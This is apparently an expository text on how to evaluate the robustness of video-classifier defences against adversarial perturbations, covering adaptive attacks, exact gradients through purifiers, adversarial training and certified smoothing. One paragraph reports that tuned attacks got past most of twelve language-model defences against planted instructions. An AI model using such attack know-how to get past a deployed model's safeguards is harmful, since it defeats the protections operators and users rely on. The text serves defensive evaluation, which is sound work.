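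A sound claim might read: "Attackers who knew the defence, saw only labels and sent up to 100,000 queries per clip fooled the system on 15% of clips at 4/255." This claim does not cover an attacker who has the model's parameters. It also no longer applies if the operator starts returning scores or publishes the model, even if the defence stays the same.

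## What must an evaluation include before a video defence is called robust?

A claim of robustness covers every perturbation within the budget, so designers have to make a serious attempt to break their own defence. Most standards for such an attempt come from work on images. They apply to video with a few additions, though meeting them takes much more computing time.

### The 2019 guide

The guide by Carlini and colleagues starts with the threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute, since anyone can fool a classifier by replacing the clip with a different one.

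The designers should then think as attackers would, work out which attacks might defeat the defence, and show that each one fails. Running well-known attacks with default settings does not meet this standard, because other researchers tuned those settings on other defences. Carlini and colleagues consider a test against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

The guide also recommends testing any new attack on a defence that others have already broken. If the attack fails there, its failure on the new defence is not evidence that the defence is robust. This check matters for video because designers often have to write or adapt their own attack code.

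Finally, designers should release their code and the trained model, so that others can re-test the defence without rebuilding it. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested defences in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Saving that time is valuable because the guide estimates that only one paper re-tests existing defences for every ten that propose new ones.

Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to judge a defence solely by whether it satisfies their checklist. They expect some useless defences would satisfy every item, and they know of strong defences that do not.

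### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Designers took much of this advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then attacked thirteen of the newer defences, all from leading machine-learning conferences, and reduced the accuracy of every one well below the published figure. In most cases it fell to the level of a baseline model. Twelve of the thirteen design teams accepted the result, and the other did not reply.

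One of the thirteen was The Odds Are Odd, the noise-based detector that was among the better performers on CIFAR-10 in Mahmood and colleagues' black-box tests.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the defences. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to change it for their own defence. The attacks that succeeded were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had tried.

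The paper concludes that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. It sorts the successful attacks into six themes, such as attacking the whole system, concentrating on the component that matters most, or changing the loss function. No theme applied to more than seven of the thirteen defences, so a program that used only one would have missed at least six.

An evaluator has to study the defence to choose a suitable loss for the attack. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Summing the loss over all versions is not consistent for a defence like VideoPure, which classifies seven purified versions of a clip and takes a vote. Suppose one perturbation gives a loss of 12 on one version and 0.1 on each of the other six, for a total of 12.6, while another gives 1.5 on each of four versions and 0.1 on each of the other three, for a total of 6.3.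 PGD maximises the sum, so it would move towards the first perturbation, which changes one vote and leaves the label correct. The second has a lower total but may change four votes and make the label wrong.

A better loss would target one wrong label and increase its margin in the four versions where it is closest to winning, since a label needs four of the seven votes to decide the result. An attacker would have to know about the vote to design this loss, because it makes sense only for a defence with seven votes.

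### What a standard attack suite can do

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a set of varied attacks with no parameters to tune. Its version of PGD adjusts the step size as it runs. This removes a common source of error and lets readers compare papers that used the same suite. But AutoAttack does not tailor its loss to each defence, so a defence that scores well against it still needs an adaptive test.

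In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same problem in language models. They got past twelve defences meant to stop the models from obeying harmful or planted instructions. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a set of adaptive attacks that runs continuously against successive versions of Gemini. Video defences also need repeated testing, because a new classifier or purifier makes a new system that the old robustness figure no longer describes. The success rates reported for Gemini don't carry over to video, since attacks on text work differently from pixel changes.

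### Exact gradients for purifiers

A tester can attack the complete system and still use a poor gradient. The exact gradient of a long purification process normally takes too much memory, so testers have approximated it. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute it exactly with a method called gradient checkpointing:

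1. Run the purifier forwards. After each step, store the intermediate picture and the random noise used, and discard everything else.
2. Start from the last step. Run that step again from its stored input, and compute how its output depends on its input.
3. Multiply this into the gradient so far, discard the working, and move back one step.

The attack uses the same amount of graphics memory however many steps the purifier has, but it takes longer because every step runs twice. In the team's measurements, it took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation ran out of memory somewhere above 150 steps, and the purifier uses 1,500.

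The table shows accuracy on 510 small images under perturbations of up to 8/255. The attacks in both columns use PGD and average over 20 random draws per step, and they differ only in the gradient they use.

| Purifier | BPDA gradient | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| A similar purifier with separate noise steps | 76.5% | 35.5% |
| Energy-based purifier, smooth version | 49.8% | 6.1% |

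Both columns come from adaptive attacks. The 6.1% in the last row was measured on a version of the purifier that the team retrained with smoother internal functions to make its gradient usable, not on the published defence.

Du and colleagues' results are also a good reason to expect that VideoPure's reported accuracy under attack is too high, although they tested only image defences. In VideoPure's tests, the attack with the most accurate gradient was Diffattack, which left the non-local network with 89.1% accuracy on UCF-101. Du and colleagues argue that Diffattack only approximates the true gradient. On the same pictures, DiffPure kept 61.6% accuracy under Diffattack but only 42.8% under their version of a similar attack, which uses the exact gradient.

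Randomness in a defence can also make an attack look stronger than it is. If a tester stops as soon as one random run of the defence gives a wrong label, a chance error counts as a successful attack. The Diffattack paper had reported 46.9% accuracy under attack for DiffPure. Du and colleagues found 61.6% when they saved the finished attacked pictures and combined 50 fresh runs of the purifier on each. Single runs also gave less consistent results, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points across three trials on 60 pictures, compared with 1.7 for fifty runs per picture.

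Testers of a randomised defence have to say whether it fails when its answer is wrong on average or when it gives a single wrong answer in several attempts. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, want a harder test, in which the defence's random choices are fixed and the attacker knows them. They concede that this setting may be less practical, but argue that a purifier is effective only if it withstands both this test and expectation over transformation (EOT).

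### A procedure for a video defence

These standards, together with the failures of earlier video defences, suggest eight steps.

1. Declare the attacker before running any attack. State the goal, the access to the classifier, the knowledge of the defence, the perturbation budget and the number of queries. Readers can then check each test against the declaration, a check that SecVid would fail.

2. Attack the classifier and the defence together, with a loss based on the system's final answer. This catches defences that work only against attackers who ignore them. The mistake can occur even in careful work. Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, report 63.8% accuracy at 8/255 for a robust classifier with a network in front that cleans the clip. They note that their attack left the cleaning network out, so the figure is a defence-unaware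 score. Extra terms in the loss are often unnecessary. When Lo and Patel added one to fool a component that selects settings inside their model, the attack became weaker.

3. Find a usable gradient through any rounding or randomness. Use the exact gradient where one exists, BPDA for parts that have none, and EOT for random choices. Then fix the random choices and attack again. If the attack fails even then, randomness cannot be the reason, and Carlini and colleagues advise looking for a fault in the attack. This step catches defences that owe their score to a bad gradient.

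4. Add transfer and query attacks, and send the queries through the defended system. Good substitutes include the undefended classifier, an adversarially trained one and a combination of several, each tried with a copy of the defence in front. At least one query attack should use only the labels. These attacks catch gradient problems that survived step 3. If they break clips that the gradient attack did not, the tester should go back and repair the gradient attack.

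5. Try perturbations that the frames share. Examples are one pattern repeated in every frame, one pattern that drifts slowly, and the flickering attack, which shifts the colour of each whole frame. They catch defences that depend on perturbations changing over time, such as shuffling or averaging frames. They can also expose gaps in training. Kinfu and Vidal trained a classifier on four other kinds of video attack, which raised its accuracy against altered frame borders from 0% to 80.2% on 100 videos. Against flickering, which the training had left out, accuracy rose only from 42.3% to 53.1%.

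6. Vary the budget, the number of steps and the step size until the attack stops improving. On UCF-101, Kinfu and Vidal found that PGD worked well only in a narrow range of step sizes. The best value was roughly 0.2 × (ε + 1), with both quantities measured in steps on the 0–255 scale, which gives 1 for a budget of 4 and 1.8 for a budget of 8. A step of a tenth of the budget, a common choice, would be 0.4 and 0.8. The formula comes from one network, so each new system needs its own search. As for the number of steps, Carlini and colleagues point out that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. This step catches attacks that the tester stopped too early or tuned badly.

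7. Report the share of videos that survive every attack, next to the accuracy on clean videos. This catches defences that specialise in one attack. A model that Lo and Patel trained on PGD alone kept 49.0% accuracy against PGD, but only 0.3% of videos survived all four of their attacks. If the defence can reject clips, the report also needs the share of ordinary clips that it rejects.

8. Release the code, the trained model and the attacked clips, with a single command that runs the whole defence on one clip. Other researchers can then look for the attack that the designers missed. The saved clips let them check the scores, including the effect of randomness, without repeating the expensive search.

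A defence that passes all eight steps may still be broken by a better attack. But its designers can say which attacks they tried and why they expected them to work, and critics have a specific result to improve on.

### What a full test costs

Jiang and colleagues needed 10.3 hours per video for one component of AutoAttack. At that rate, their full set of 101 clips from UCF-101 would have taken 43 days on one machine.

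Testers can save some computing time without weakening the evaluation. If the final figure is the share of videos that survive every attack, they can run fast attacks first and use the slow ones only on the videos that survive. Temporal translation, a fairly fast attack, had already broken 45 of the 101 clips for VideoPure with the non-local network. Leaving those out would cut the 43 days to 24. Testers can also skip EOT for a defence that makes no random choices, such as VideoPure, which avoids repeating every step 20 times.

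Smaller samples are less precise, but they can still expose a large exaggeration. Suppose a defence is reported to have 90% robust accuracy, and a strong attack breaks six of ten randomly chosen clips. If the reported figure were correct, this would happen about once in 7,000 such tests. Ten clips are much less useful for confirming a claim, because an attack that breaks none of them could still break up to a quarter of all clips, at 95% confidence. A sensible plan is to develop the attack on ten clips and run the finished version on a hundred.

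Gradient checkpointing saves memory but takes more time. On 32 × 32 pixel images, each experiment by Du and colleagues took 4.5 days for the energy-based purifier and nine days for DiffPure. Checkpointing still seems practical for VideoPure, even though it handles video, because VideoPure needs only about six steps in each direction and works on a compressed clip of roughly 100,000 values. Storing the intermediate results therefore takes almost no memory.

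At VideoPure's speed of 8.5 seconds per clip, one PGD step takes about 50 seconds if the backward pass takes twice as long as the forward pass and checkpointing doubles the total. A hundred steps on each of a hundred clips would then take about six days on one graphics card. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because the attacker also has to differentiate through the gradient computed in VideoPure's optimisation stage. This is feasible, since Du and colleagues did it for a purifier with 1,500 such optimisation steps.

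Testers can also reduce computation by using shorter or smaller clips. Lo and Patel used 40 frames of 112 × 112 pixels, which is less than a third as many values as a 32-frame clip at 224 × 224. The result then describes only the smaller system. It may overstate the robustness of the full system, because the attacker has fewer values to change within the same budget. It is safer to develop an attack on the small version and score it on the full one. The same applies to shortening the purifier while computing gradients, as in FMVP's evaluation. Any clip that fools the full system is a valid adversarial example, but an attack may fail because of the shortcut rather than because the defence is robust.

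### Adversarial training

Some defences are easier to test properly. Adversarial training builds robustness into the classifier's own parameters, θ, by solving

min over θ of the average over clips (x, y) of [ max over all x′ with max |x′ − x| ≤ ε of L( f(x′), y ) ].

Adversarial training uses PGD to attack each training clip, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the attacked clip. The result is an ordinary, differentiable network, so a tester can run PGD on the whole system without BPDA or EOT. The measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound on the true value, but it depends on fewer approximations.

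Kinfu and Vidal trained several versions of one video classifier and attacked each with white-box PGD, using the step size they had found to be best. The table gives accuracy on UCF-101.

| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| PGD at 8/255, best step size | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% |
| PGD at 8/255, much larger steps | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% |
| PGD with a budget rising from 0 to 12/255 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% |

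The robust accuracies are low, and achieving them lowered clean accuracy by about 30 points. But they are more believable than many of the 70% to 90% scores for purifiers, because the attacker had full access to everything that was tested. Oddly, training on the strongest attacks gave poor results. Raising the budget gradually worked better, although the gap between training and test accuracy grew as the budget rose.

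Lo and Patel compared black-box and white-box tests on MultiBN, an adversarially trained video model. It classified 74.2% of clean UCF-101 videos correctly. PGD examples computed on an ordinary substitute network reduced this only to 73.6%, but white-box PGD reduced it to 44.6%. Across all four kinds of attack, the model classified 63.5% of videos correctly under the black-box versions and 34.8% under the white-box ones. Black-box testing therefore overstated robustness by about 29 percentage points, even for a model that was more robust than an ordinary one.

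The 44.6% is probably too high as well, because each attack ran for only five steps. Kinfu and Vidal criticise the paper for relying on weak attacks.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because every update needs a new attack on every clip in the batch. With five steps of PGD, each update takes roughly six times as much computation as usual. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls adversarial training from scratch impractical for large models that handle both pictures and text. Its method retrains only the part that processes the picture and then puts it back into the full model. The work covers still images, and the main examples use a perturbation limit of 2/255. Once adversarial training is finished, though, a classifier usually runs as fast as an ordinary one, whereas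 a purifier needs extra computation for every clip.

### Guarantees that need no attack

A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's label for a given clip. Such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound. If the proofs are correct, no later attack can overturn the lower bound.

Randomised smoothing is the best-known method for large networks. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. Hwang and colleagues used such noise as an ordinary defence for video, but the main attraction of smoothing is the guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

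Suppose that the classifier gives the right label on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. A perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by some length r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. The shifted cloud overlaps the original one, which limits how far p can fall. Whatever the classifier does, the new share is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

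where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half, so the label cannot change, as long as

r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale and p = 0.99, the guaranteed length is about 0.58.

Video is difficult because a clip contains so many values. If an attacker changes each of d values by ε, the perturbation has length ε√d. For a clip with 4.8 million values and a budget of 4/255, that length is about 34. A perturbation of length 0.58 spread evenly over the same clip changes each value by only about a fifteenth of one step on the 0–255 scale.

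More noise would extend the guarantee, but covering a length of 34 would take so much that no classifier could recognise the action. The system has to estimate p from a sample. If it classifies all of 100,000 noisy copies correctly, it can be 99.9% confident that Φ⁻¹(p) is at least 3.8. σ would then have to be about 9, which is nine times the whole range from black to white. This calculation is consistent with Hwang and colleagues' results at 4/255, where two smoothing defences fell below 1% accuracy under an adaptive attack.

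Smoothing can still certify robustness to changes confined to a small part of the clip if their total magnitude is small, but it is slow. Song and colleagues' defended classifiers took 14 to 34 milliseconds per video, so classifying 100,000 copies of one clip would take about 23 to 57 minutes.

Other methods analyse the network directly and need no sampling, but Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the calculations were often impossible even for modest networks. Most of the methods that worked required designers to build the network with the proof in mind. Carlini and colleagues also pointed out that a certificate covers only the inputs it was computed for, so even with proofs for a hundred test clips, robust accuracy on new videos remains a statistical estimate.
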